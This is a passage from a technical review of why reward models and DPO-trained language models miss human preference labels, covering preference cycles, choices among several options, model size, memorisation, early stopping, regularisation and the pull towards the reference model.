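When both numbers can vary, each response is a point on a plane, and the model can represent a cycle by placing the points around a circle. If A, B and C are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are each 0.87. Shrinking these values by 2% makes each probability 70%, which matches the 7-to-3 example. The full model uses several pairs of numbers and weights each pair according to the prompt.

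To test the general preference model, the team built four sets of artificial cycles from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of choices correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four were above 61%. A model that gives each response a single score can predict at most 66.7% of choices in a cycle of three, so those three results were fairly close to the limit.

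The team also trained both types of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the general preference model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9%. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain these gains. RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one, so a single score could in principle order every pair correctly. The extra numbers may have helped the model learn in some other way, particularly when the base model was small.

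Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the general preference model. With a fixed number of dimensions, it can't always represent a cycle together with another response that beats everything in the cycle. Their hybrid model solves this by adding an ordinary score:

log odds = (score of i − score of j) + cyclic term

The cyclic term has the same form as the general preference model. A response that beats all the others can get a high score, and the cyclic term models the remaining preferences.

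The test used artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to identify the best response, then approached 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response and reached a higher final accuracy. A general preference model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

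The differences were small on ordinary data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2. For each model that can represent cycles, it gives the result for the better of two sizes.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The general preference model's large advantage on the original RewardBench almost disappeared in this test. The hybrid leads by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, and some of the team's other changes had effects of similar size. For example, removing a limit on the length of the cyclic vectors raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter version by 0.6 points.

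Even this small gain may have little to do with cycles. The cyclic term represents cycles and nothing else if the responses' vectors average to zero. They did not in a trained model that the team checked, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may also capture some ordinary ranking. Neither paper reports how many training comparisons its models missed, which would test more directly whether cycles contribute to misfit.

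### How other options affect a choice

So far, each choice has been between two responses. When annotators choose the best of a larger set, a reward model can learn the wrong ranking even if nobody's preferences contain a cycle. The standard way to extend the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets is:

P(choose response i) = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all responses shown

This formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. If we add "feline", the cat lovers will divide their choices between two words for the same animal, so "dog" should still get half and the other two a quarter each. But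 with equal scores, the formula gives each option a third.

A reward model can therefore give a popular type of response too low a score when the people who prefer it split their choices between similar responses. In another of their examples, 60% of people prefer one type of response and 40% prefer another. If the options are two responses of the popular type and one of the other type, each popular response gets 30% of the choices and the other response gets 40%. Training then scores the less popular type higher by log(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

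In a December 2023 experiment, the team showed that this can happen with real language models. They used one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question the other 70%. As the annotator, it chose one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether it saw two options or four.

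A small reward model trained on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer predicted about 70% of new choices between such pairs correctly. When each training choice instead included one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy on the same kind of pairs fell below 50%. The reward model then tended to give GPT-3.5's answers higher scores, although most of the simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's.

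The arithmetic is the same as in the previous example. The GPT-3.5 answer got about 30% of the choices, while each GPT-4 answer got about 23%. Xu and colleagues showed that if a reward model must give all responses of the same type the same score, a type gets the lower score when its share of the choices is smaller than its share of the options. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of the options but got only 70% of the choices, so they would get the lower score.

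The experiment used one prompt, simulated annotators, and sets that always contained three similar answers, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairs might help, but simply pairing the chosen answer with each rejected one would not be enough here. Out of 100 choices, the 30 for GPT-3.5 would each give it three wins over GPT-4, while the 70 for GPT-4 would each give GPT-4 one win over GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 would still lead by 90 wins to 70.

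Full rankings solve this particular problem. If 70 annotators rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer and 30 do the opposite, GPT-4 wins 210 of the 300 comparisons between the two models, or 70%, which is the correct share. InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the responses they saw, so its training data should not have this bias.

Rankings can still depend on the options shown if seeing one response changes how a person judges the others. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with AI judges. They showed a judge responses A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the judge's preference between A and B had reversed. This happened in 7.1% to 10.5% of samples when the swapped response came last, and in 13.5% to 17.0% when it came first. Some of these reversals may be inconsistency that would also have appeared if the judge had seen the same three responses twice.

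When developers split a ranking into pairs, the reward model's input leaves out the other responses the annotator saw. If two annotators saw A and B alongside different responses and ranked them in opposite orders, the model can fit only one of their choices.

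## Model size and what reward models memorise

A reward model can lack the capacity to store every label, or the capacity to recognise what made one response better than the other.

Suppose an annotator rejects a response because it gives the wrong year for a battle. If the underlying language model never learned the date, the reward model has no way to detect the mistake, though it can still memorise the label if it has enough capacity. A model that did learn the date can fit the comparison without memorising the label, and can catch similar mistakes in new responses.

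By the rough estimates given earlier, reward models have ample room to store their training comparisons, so poor recognition is a more plausible cause of misses than limited storage. A model that can't recognise why one response was preferred can fit the comparison only by memorising it, and developers often stop training after one epoch, before the model has memorised much.

### Gains in accuracy from larger models

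If poor recognition causes many of the misses, larger models should be clearly better at predicting people's choices. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling in model size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the training data raised it by about 1.1. Going from the smallest model to the largest takes a little over six doublings, which amounts to a gain of roughly 11 points.

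In 2022, Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. On OpenAI's summaries, however, Anthropic found a more complicated pattern, so the figure of 1.8 points may depend on the details of training.

Other teams found smaller gains. *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, reports about 0.4 points for each doubling of the reward model's size and 1.8 for each doubling of the number of comparisons. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), average accuracy on human labels rose from 62.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% with 7 billion, or about 0.8 points per doubling. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports 65% accuracy for a reward model with 32 billion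 parameters, marginally better than one with 6 billion. The model's developers took this as a sign that size has limited benefits.

These accuracies depend both on how well the reward model recognises the better response and on how noisy the labels are. OpenAI's summary team also measured recognition more directly, using tests in which one response was better for a known reason.

| The model had to prefer | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | People |
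|---|---|---|---|
| The original summary to one with the participants' roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | not reported |
| A summary with a small improvement to the unedited one | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| A summary with an improvement that made it shorter | not reported | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The larger model made fewer than half as many errors on swapped roles as the smaller one. It came close to human evaluators on small improvements, but fell well behind them when the improvement shortened the summary. The likely cause is a bias towards longer summaries, since the model could evidently detect many improvements of this size.

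Accuracy may also understate the benefit of a larger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write their verdicts as text, and used head-to-head contests to rate the language models trained with them. Each doubling of the reward model's size added 116 to 136 Elo points to the language model's rating, depending on whether the reward model reasoned before giving its verdict. A language model with a lead of that size wins about two thirds of contests.

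### Fifteen million forum comparisons

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of model size using a much larger dataset of 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Its lead author, Binghai Wang, had also led the ten-model measurement. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question that had different net votes, with the asker's acceptance of an answer counted as an extra vote.

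The table shows how the loss on test sets from other sources changed as models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters each made a single pass through their training data.

| Kind of test | What decides the better response | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | The other response has an inserted error or misses the point | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Objective (6 sets) | A checkable answer in code, mathematics, knowledge or instruction following | Did not improve on any | Fell slightly on two and rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six |
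| Subjective (3 sets) | Votes from Chatbot Arena, scores from HelpSteer2's annotators, or GPT-4's labels | Did not fall | Did not fall | Did not fall |

The objective results are good evidence that recognition depends on size. All three models trained on the same labels, but only the largest model's judgements improved in every objective test.

On the subjective tests, the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters had similar losses, while the smallest model's loss was clearly different. These tests are the closest to the data used to train most reward models, so the reason the two larger models performed similarly matters for understanding why reward models fail to fit that data.

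### Style or a ceiling

Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. As the models grew and trained for longer, their predictions depended less on differences in length and formatting between answers. Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 may still favour long, formatted answers. If so, a model that stops rewarding style will lose accuracy on their labels even as it gets better at judging content.

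To test this, the team measured length, lists, headings and bold text in each response, and combined the differences with the score gap:

adjusted gap = α × score gap + β × style differences

They chose the weights that best fitted the test labels, then compared the loss with the result when β was fixed at zero. The adjustment lowered the loss substantially on Chatbot Arena and GPT-4's labels, and by more for larger models and with more training. With the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, although it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. More training data still didn't help, and the team didn't explain why.

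A simpler explanation is that annotators disagree so often that reward models already fit the labels nearly as well as possible, and more scale can't help. HelpSteer2 seems to match this explanation better than the one about style. Its loss was also flat, but adjusting for style hardly changed the loss, and its annotators often disagreed.

Other results in the paper show that the ceiling can't fully explain the Chatbot Arena result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on two million forum comparisons matched 63.1% of the votes. A model of the same size trained on about 800,000 ordinary preference comparisons matched 65.5%, so the forum-trained model had room to improve. The most likely reason it didn't is that forum users and Chatbot Arena voters want somewhat different things, and only some of those differences are about style. The paper has no similar comparison for HelpSteer2, where a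 ceiling remains plausible.

The models trained on those 800,000 comparisons also show how much size helps when the training data is closer to the test data. The table gives their accuracy without adjusting for style.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4's helpfulness labels | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 78.8% | 79.1% |
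| Programming problems | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| Difficult knowledge questions | 67.6% | 78.5% |
| Inserted factual errors | 57.0% | 77.1% |

Making the reward model ten times larger added about 2 points on Chatbot Arena votes and 9 to 20 points on most tests with a definite answer. One mathematics test was an exception, but another in the paper showed a gain of almost 12 points. On inserted errors, adjusting for style raised the smaller model's accuracy to 82.2% and the larger model's to 85.7%. The smaller model could therefore detect most of the errors, but style often outweighed them in its scores.

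A reward model that gets better at recognising correct answers can miss a preference when the voter chose the wrong answer. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, the voter chose a false proof over a response with a valid counterexample, and a WorldPM model scored the false proof 2.6 points lower. The team picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but a larger model would be more likely to contradict this kind of label.

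On the forum data, models also learned to predict preferences for longer answers before preferences for shorter ones. On held-out comparisons, accuracy reached 82% very early in training when the chosen answer was the longer one, then stayed about level. When the chosen answer was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly. The models' predictions followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, though less so in larger models. A small or briefly trained model is therefore likely to get many comparisons wrong when people preferred the shorter answer.

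### Measuring memorisation

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model fits a training comparison by recognising what made one response better or by memorising the label. Verhoeven and colleagues separated the two by training models with and without each comparison. Their measure is called counterfactual memorisation:

counterfactual memorisation = seen probability − unseen probability

The seen probability is the average probability that models trained on a comparison give to the annotator's choice. The unseen probability is the same average for models trained without it. Memorisation is the seen probability minus the unseen probability. If a comparison has a seen probability of 0.9 and an unseen probability of 0.3, its memorisation is 0.6, and most models fit it only because it was in their training data. A comparison with values of 0.95 and 0.9 hardly needs memorising. Memorisation is also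 near zero when both probabilities are low, so the team analysed them separately as well.

Computing this exactly would mean retraining the model for every comparison. The team instead trained 25 models on different subsets of each dataset, so each comparison was in 20 subsets and left out of five. They held out all of a person's comparisons together so a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from the rest.

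The study used about 58,000 comparisons from PRISM, in which 21 language models wrote the responses and users scored each response from 1 to 100. It also used about 137,000 English comparisons from Community Alignment, in which users picked their favourite of four responses from a single model.

All the main reward models started from a version of Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters. To save computing time, the team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, here 22.5 million. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the lower of the earlier storage estimates, the added parameters could hold about 18 million labels, more than 100 times as many as the larger dataset contains. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that low-rank adaptation memorises less than full training, so the results may understate memorisation in ordinary reward models.

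After three epochs, the models fitted most of the training comparisons. Most of the fitted comparisons also had high unseen probabilities, and few comparisons had high memorisation. The paper shows these results on a map but doesn't report the share of comparisons the models missed, so the results can't be compared directly with the 25% misfit on HH-RLHF. Held-out accuracy was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment, slightly lower than after one epoch.

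### What the models memorised

To find out which comparisons models memorise, the team measured 84 features of each response, such as its length, its tone and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about users and models. A small neural network then predicted the seen and unseen probabilities from these features, and the team used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

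The table shows the average size of each group's effect. Higher numbers mean that the group mattered more.

| Group of features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community Alignment, seen | Community Alignment, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
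| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Verhoeven and colleagues concluded from this analysis that reward models memorise the wrong comparisons. The stronger a user's preference, the better models fitted it after training, but strength mattered much less for comparisons they hadn't seen. The team argues that a good reward model would learn general rules and memorise only close or controversial cases. Instead, training lowers the loss by widening the score gaps in comparisons the model already ranks correctly.

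This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the loss used to train the PRISM models included a margin term based on the strength of each user's preference. Strong preferences therefore got special treatment in training. Llama 2's developers had used the term to improve results on responses that people saw as clearly different, and the paper quotes their observation that it makes a reward model worse on similar ones.

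In Community Alignment, the team had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had answered. A weak preference means that users chose differently, and a model can't fit opposing choices between the same two responses, whatever it memorises. The low seen probabilities could therefore come from split labels alone. The strong preferences may also not have been easy for the models. In PRISM, strength made almost no difference to unseen probability except at the extremes.

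The team also concludes that reward models memorise traces of how a dataset was made. In PRISM, the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' average ranking. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the unseen probability was much lower, but the seen probability was only moderately lower. The reward models had apparently learned which language models people like and then memorised exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues treat model identity as an artefact, but better models presumably wrote better responses, so some of this effect may reflect response quality.

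In Community Alignment, the most notable group was users with at most a secondary education, whose choices were especially hard to predict when the models had not trained on them. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. The team found no difference in their English or their topics and concluded that the models had memorised their level of education. It seems more likely that the models memorised these users' choices one by one. When one of these users was held out, most of the others were still in the training data, so models that had learned a taste the group shared should have predicted the held-out user's choices well.

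The third conclusion, that models overuse length and compliance, has the best support. In both datasets, length and complexity mattered about twice as much for unseen comparisons as for seen ones. On unseen comparisons, the models tended to favour the longer or more complex response and the one that did what the user asked. They fitted many exceptions only after training on them. In a separate analysis of PRISM, the most memorised comparisons often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. This agrees with WorldPM's results on forum data, where models took much longer to learn comparisons with a shorter chosen response.

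### Comparisons that remain poorly fitted

Three characteristics mark the comparisons that the models still fitted poorly after training:

- the user scored the two responses almost equally
- the same language model wrote both responses
- different users chose different responses to the same prompt

In PRISM, comparisons with middling seen and unseen probabilities also tended to involve responses that took a side on controversial political topics. Fit was worse when the user had preferred a refusal.

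These characteristics suggest that the remaining misses are mostly close or disputed comparisons, rather than ones the reward models lack the capacity to memorise. Two responses from the same model differ little, so the reward model has few features to learn from and the user's choice may have been nearly arbitrary. The margin term probably also made close comparisons in PRISM harder to fit.

The evidence is correlational. The features explained 56% of the variation in seen probability in PRISM and 63% in Community Alignment, but no more than 39% of the variation in memorisation. The unseen probabilities are also noisy because only five models were trained without each comparison.

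The team repeated a smaller version of the PRISM study with a 3-billion-parameter model and ten training runs. The probabilities closely tracked those of the smaller model, and the same features mattered most. Probabilities rose slightly for seen examples and hardly changed for unseen ones, so the larger model memorised a little more without recognising much more. The team doesn't extend its conclusions to models with more than 10 billion parameters. That caution is reasonable because some abilities in WorldPM's objective tests appeared only in its largest model.

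### How much misfit size could explain

The gains per doubling can be used to estimate roughly how a larger model would affect the 25% misfit on HH-RLHF, which was measured on ten models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows what each trend would imply for a model ten times as large, or about 3.3 doublings.

| Source | Labels to predict | Points per doubling | Points from a tenfold increase |
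|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Choices between summaries | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | Helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena votes | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| *WebGPT* | Choices between answers to questions | 0.4 | 1.3 |

These gains are for held-out comparisons. The ten models probably trained for only one epoch. If so, their training accuracy was probably not far above their held-out accuracy, and similar gains might apply to both. If they do, a 70-billion-parameter model would still miss 19% to 24% of the training comparisons. Limited recognition would then explain at most about a quarter of a 7-billion-parameter model's misses, and probably less, since three of the four trends imply gains of under 3 points.

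Recognition should matter more in datasets where the label depends on correctness, such as comparisons between programs or between answers to difficult questions. The estimate also assumes the same amount of training, because more epochs would let a large model memorise many of the remaining labels.

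## Early stopping and other limits placed on fitting

Developers could reduce a reward model's misfit by training it for longer, but they usually stop after one epoch because further passes tend to make the model less accurate on new comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single epoch because reward models overfit extremely fast. It adds that validation accuracy above 75% is often a sign of overfitting to quirks in the annotation.

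### Why exceptions take longer to learn

Each comparison contributes to one update per epoch, so in a single epoch the model trains thousands of times on a pattern shared by thousands of comparisons, but only once on anything specific to one comparison.

Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 750 of 1,000 comparisons and the shorter one in the other 250. A simple model has one length number shared by all comparisons, and a private number for each comparison that it can use only to memorise that comparison. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses is the private number plus the length number if the longer response won, or the private number minus the length number if the shorter one won.

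All the numbers start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.01. By the end of the first epoch, the length number is about 0.9, close to the 1.1 at which the updates from the two groups would cancel out. No private number has moved by more than 0.01. The model orders the 750 comparisons correctly and gets the 250 exceptions wrong, so its misfit is 25%. With more training, the private numbers of the exceptions grow about three times as fast as the others, because the update gives more weight to comparisons the model gets wrong. After about 195 epochs they exceed the length number, and the misfit falls to zero.

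Real reward models need far fewer epochs than this simple model to memorise the exceptions, because a large network has many ways to single out a comparison. In the simple model, a comparison's private number doesn't affect any other comparison, so it would still get 75% of new comparisons right after memorising the exceptions. In a real network, memorising one label also shifts the scores of other responses, and how much harm this does depends on the details of training.

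### What happens in later epochs

Cohere's reward models had the worst outcome, collapsing in a second epoch. *Command A*, the company's April 2025 paper, attributes the collapse to memorisation, but its description of the method gives no accuracy figures.

Cohere trained its reward model in two stages on different data, so that the model could keep learning from new comparisons instead of repeating old ones. The first stage was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, with batches of 16 instead of 1,024 and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. If an ensemble's label contradicted the human one, Cohere moved the comparison to the first stage, which left the most trusted labels for last.

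Verhoeven and colleagues saw a much smaller decline. Between the first epoch and the third, their reward models' held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Longer runs had substantially worse validation scores.

The effect of extra epochs also depends on the learning rate. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models for one, two and three epochs, starting from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the reward models' average benchmark scores.

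| Starting model | Training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 | The same | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 | The same | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

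At the two lower rates, a second epoch always helped, though sometimes by less than a point, and a third usually reversed some of the gain. At the highest rate, each extra epoch lowered the score by around 3 points. Eight of the eighteen best models in the team's comparison of starting models and datasets had trained for two epochs.

The most damaged reward model, trained for three epochs at the highest rate, was still useful for training a language model with PPO. The language model's average score on other tests was 60.2, against 60.7 with the reward model trained for one epoch at the same rate. The three-epoch model did worse at choosing the best of 16 responses, where the average fell from 51.5 to 48.0.

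These scores measure performance on a benchmark with its own prompts, so they don't show how accuracy changed on the training comparisons or on held-out comparisons of the same kind. GPT-4o's labels are also probably more consistent than those of a large group of people, so fewer of them would be arbitrary and memorising them would do less harm. Cohere's collapse may have been partly due to its high learning rate, which peaked at 0.00004 in the first stage, but its batches may also have been much larger, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

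### Limits that only shrink score gaps

Some forms of regularisation hold back the size of the gaps and leave the order of the responses alone. Label smoothing is the simplest. At a rate of 0.1, the training program treats every label as if 90% of annotators had made that choice and 10% the opposite one. The loss for one comparison becomes:

loss = −0.9 log σ(score gap) − 0.1 log σ(−score gap)

The smoothed loss is lowest where σ(score gap) = 0.9, at a gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Without smoothing, a wider gap always lowers the loss. The 2.2 gap is still positive, so smoothing alone doesn't reverse the order of a pair.

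Smoothing also leaves the favoured response unchanged when annotators disagree. If a share p of them chose a response, smoothing turns p into 0.1 + 0.8p, which is above one half exactly when p is. In the pancake example, 70% becomes 66% and the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but the model misses the same three comparisons.

When comparisons push the same parameters in different directions, label smoothing may even help the model fit the comparisons it gets wrong. Smoothing changes the weight of each comparison in the update from σ(−score gap) to 0.9 − σ(score gap). The weight of a comparison missed by 2 points falls only from 0.88 to 0.78, but the weight of one fitted by 2 points falls from 0.12 to 0.02. If all the gradients are the same size, it then takes 41 fitted comparisons to outweigh the missed one, instead of eight.

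Cohere's graded labels work in the same way. A label of 0.999 sets a target gap of 6.9, and a label of 0.5, for a tie, sets a target of 0. (Developers can also use soft labels to repair suspect data, which is a different purpose.)

A penalty on overconfidence has a similar effect. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a loss term that pushes back harder as the predicted probability approaches 1. With the model's other settings fixed, the push roughly doubles each time the predicted chance of the opposite choice halves. This stops the score gap from growing without limit.

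Verhoeven and colleagues used another term, which keeps the scores centred and does not directly affect the gaps. Any of these methods could still change which response scores higher when the gap is close to zero, because all the comparisons share parameters.

### Limits that change which comparisons are missed

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training. Applying it only to the scoring layer of a finished model would shrink all the score gaps in proportion, without changing the order of responses. During training, however, it counteracts the loss, and it most easily outweighs the loss for parameters that only a few comparisons support.

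The 1,000-comparison example shows the difference. All the comparisons act on the length number, while only one acts on each private number. Suppose the developer adds a penalty to the total loss:

penalty = (λ / 2) × sum of the squares of all the numbers

If λ is below about 0.41, weight decay delays memorisation, but the model eventually fits all 250 exceptions. If λ is higher, the private numbers never grow large enough to overcome the length number, which the penalty hardly affects, so the model keeps missing the exceptions however long it trains.

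Low-rank adaptation also reduces memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to the small number of added parameters, which have to carry all the changes. But their own ten-epoch runs with low-rank adaptation still showed signs of complete memorisation. For datasets of this size, the method seems to delay the memorisation of exceptions more than prevent it.

A low learning rate works much like stopping early. In the example, a learning rate of 0.005 would roughly double the number of epochs before the model gets the exceptions right, without changing the eventual result. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the model trained at the lowest rate gained 2.9 points from a second epoch, probably because it hadn't finished learning the shared patterns in the first.

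### The pull towards the reference model in DPO

In DPO, the main limit is a pull towards the reference model, usually the language model that training starts from. The limit is easiest to see in log likelihoods. A response's likelihood is the probability that the model would write exactly that text, and its natural logarithm is measured in nats. Let L be the log likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let L_ref be the same difference under the reference model. The loss is:

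loss = −log σ(β × (L − L_ref))

The quantity in brackets after σ replaces the score gap. β controls how strongly the model is pulled toward the reference model. When β is large, even a small departure from the reference model produces a wide gap, so training does little to move the model further.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how limited fitting affects the way models rank responses. It measured ranking accuracy, or how often a language model gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Most of the models tested, including some trained with RLHF, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

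They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, and those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal language model satisfies:

L_ideal = L_ref + (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α))

The formula is the same for DPO and for RLHF with a penalty on departing from the reference model. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals α, so β × (L − L_ref) = log(α / (1 − α)). Dividing by β gives the formula.

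Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats, β is 0.1, and 80% of raters prefer the chosen response. The ideal shift is log(4) / 0.1 ≈ 13.9 nats. After that shift, the model still favours the rejected response by 6.1 nats.

| | Reference model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| L, chosen minus rejected | −20 | −6.1 |
| How many times likelier the rejected response is | About 485 million | About 460 |
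| β × (L − L_ref) | 0 | 1.39 |
| Predicted share of raters who prefer the chosen response | 50% | 80% |

The order stays wrong even though training has worked perfectly. It would be correct if more than 88% of raters preferred the chosen response, or if the developer halved β, which would double the shift to 27.7 nats. A difference of 20 nats is not extreme. If each token lowers a response's log likelihood by about 1 nat, 20 extra tokens produce that difference.

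### How far real models fall short of the ideal

Chen and colleagues used the formula to compare real models with their ideal versions on the Alpaca Farm dataset. Because the ideal depends on β, the table gives the median over a range of β values. Longer responses have lower likelihoods, so they also calculated ranking accuracy after adjusting for length.

| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
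|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Accuracy below 50% is probably due to length, since people often prefer longer responses. The ideal figures are probably too high. Where all the raters agreed, the team replaced α = 1 with a slightly smaller number, because the ideal shift would otherwise be infinite. But agreement among a few raters doesn't mean that nearly everyone would agree, and a lower α would leave more of the reference model's errors in place.

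Chen and colleagues trained three language models with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked the responses in 1,000 of the training comparisons. In a five-epoch run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss fell steadily. But at the lowest validation loss, where early stopping would end training, the model had corrected less than 10% of the comparisons that the reference model ranked in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after long overfitting.

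The team proved that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the trained model ranks the two responses correctly only when its loss on that comparison is at or below −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.13 to correct an error of 20 nats and to 0.007 for one of 50 nats.

In the 20-nat example, the ideal model's loss on a label favouring the chosen response is 0.22, which is too high for it to rank the two responses correctly. A model can rank them correctly only if it becomes more certain than the raters are. This can happen in practice because most datasets have one label per comparison, and the loss on a single label always falls as the gap between the responses widens.

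### Likelihood and implicit reward

These results measure something different from a reward model's misfit. DPO also gives each response an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of its likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the reference model. In the example, the likelihoods rank the two responses in the wrong order, but the chosen response's implicit reward is 1.39 higher than the rejected one's, which ranks them correctly and predicts the raters' split exactly.

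Chen and colleagues distinguish between a DPO model's likelihoods and its implicit reward. They focus on likelihood because developers use the trained model to write responses, and it writes them according to likelihood. But reward model benchmarks usually score a DPO model by its implicit reward. In the training runs on HH-RLHF, the average implicit reward gap widened even among comparisons whose likelihoods stayed in the wrong order.

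The ranking accuracy of under 60% therefore isn't comparable to the 75% training accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ten reward models. An ordinary reward model isn't tied to a reference model's likelihoods, so they can't explain its errors. They affect the language model that developers train afterwards, which may still favour a rejected response even when the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

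Ranking more pairs of responses correctly doesn't necessarily make a language model better at writing them. Chen and colleagues found that early in training, ranking accuracy rose with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of another model. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that further widening the gaps between preferred and rejected responses damages writing abilities the model acquired before preference training.

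### What later work has changed

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later explained in more detail why wrong orders persist. DPO gives a comparison less weight as soon as the model improves on the reference model, even if the order is still wrong. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 nats higher than the preferred one, and the trained model gives it one 1 nat higher. With β = 1, the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

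The example exaggerates the problem for small errors. With β = 0.1, a value the team used in its DPO experiments, the weight would still be 0.45. The reduced weight matters most when the reference model is wrong by tens of nats.

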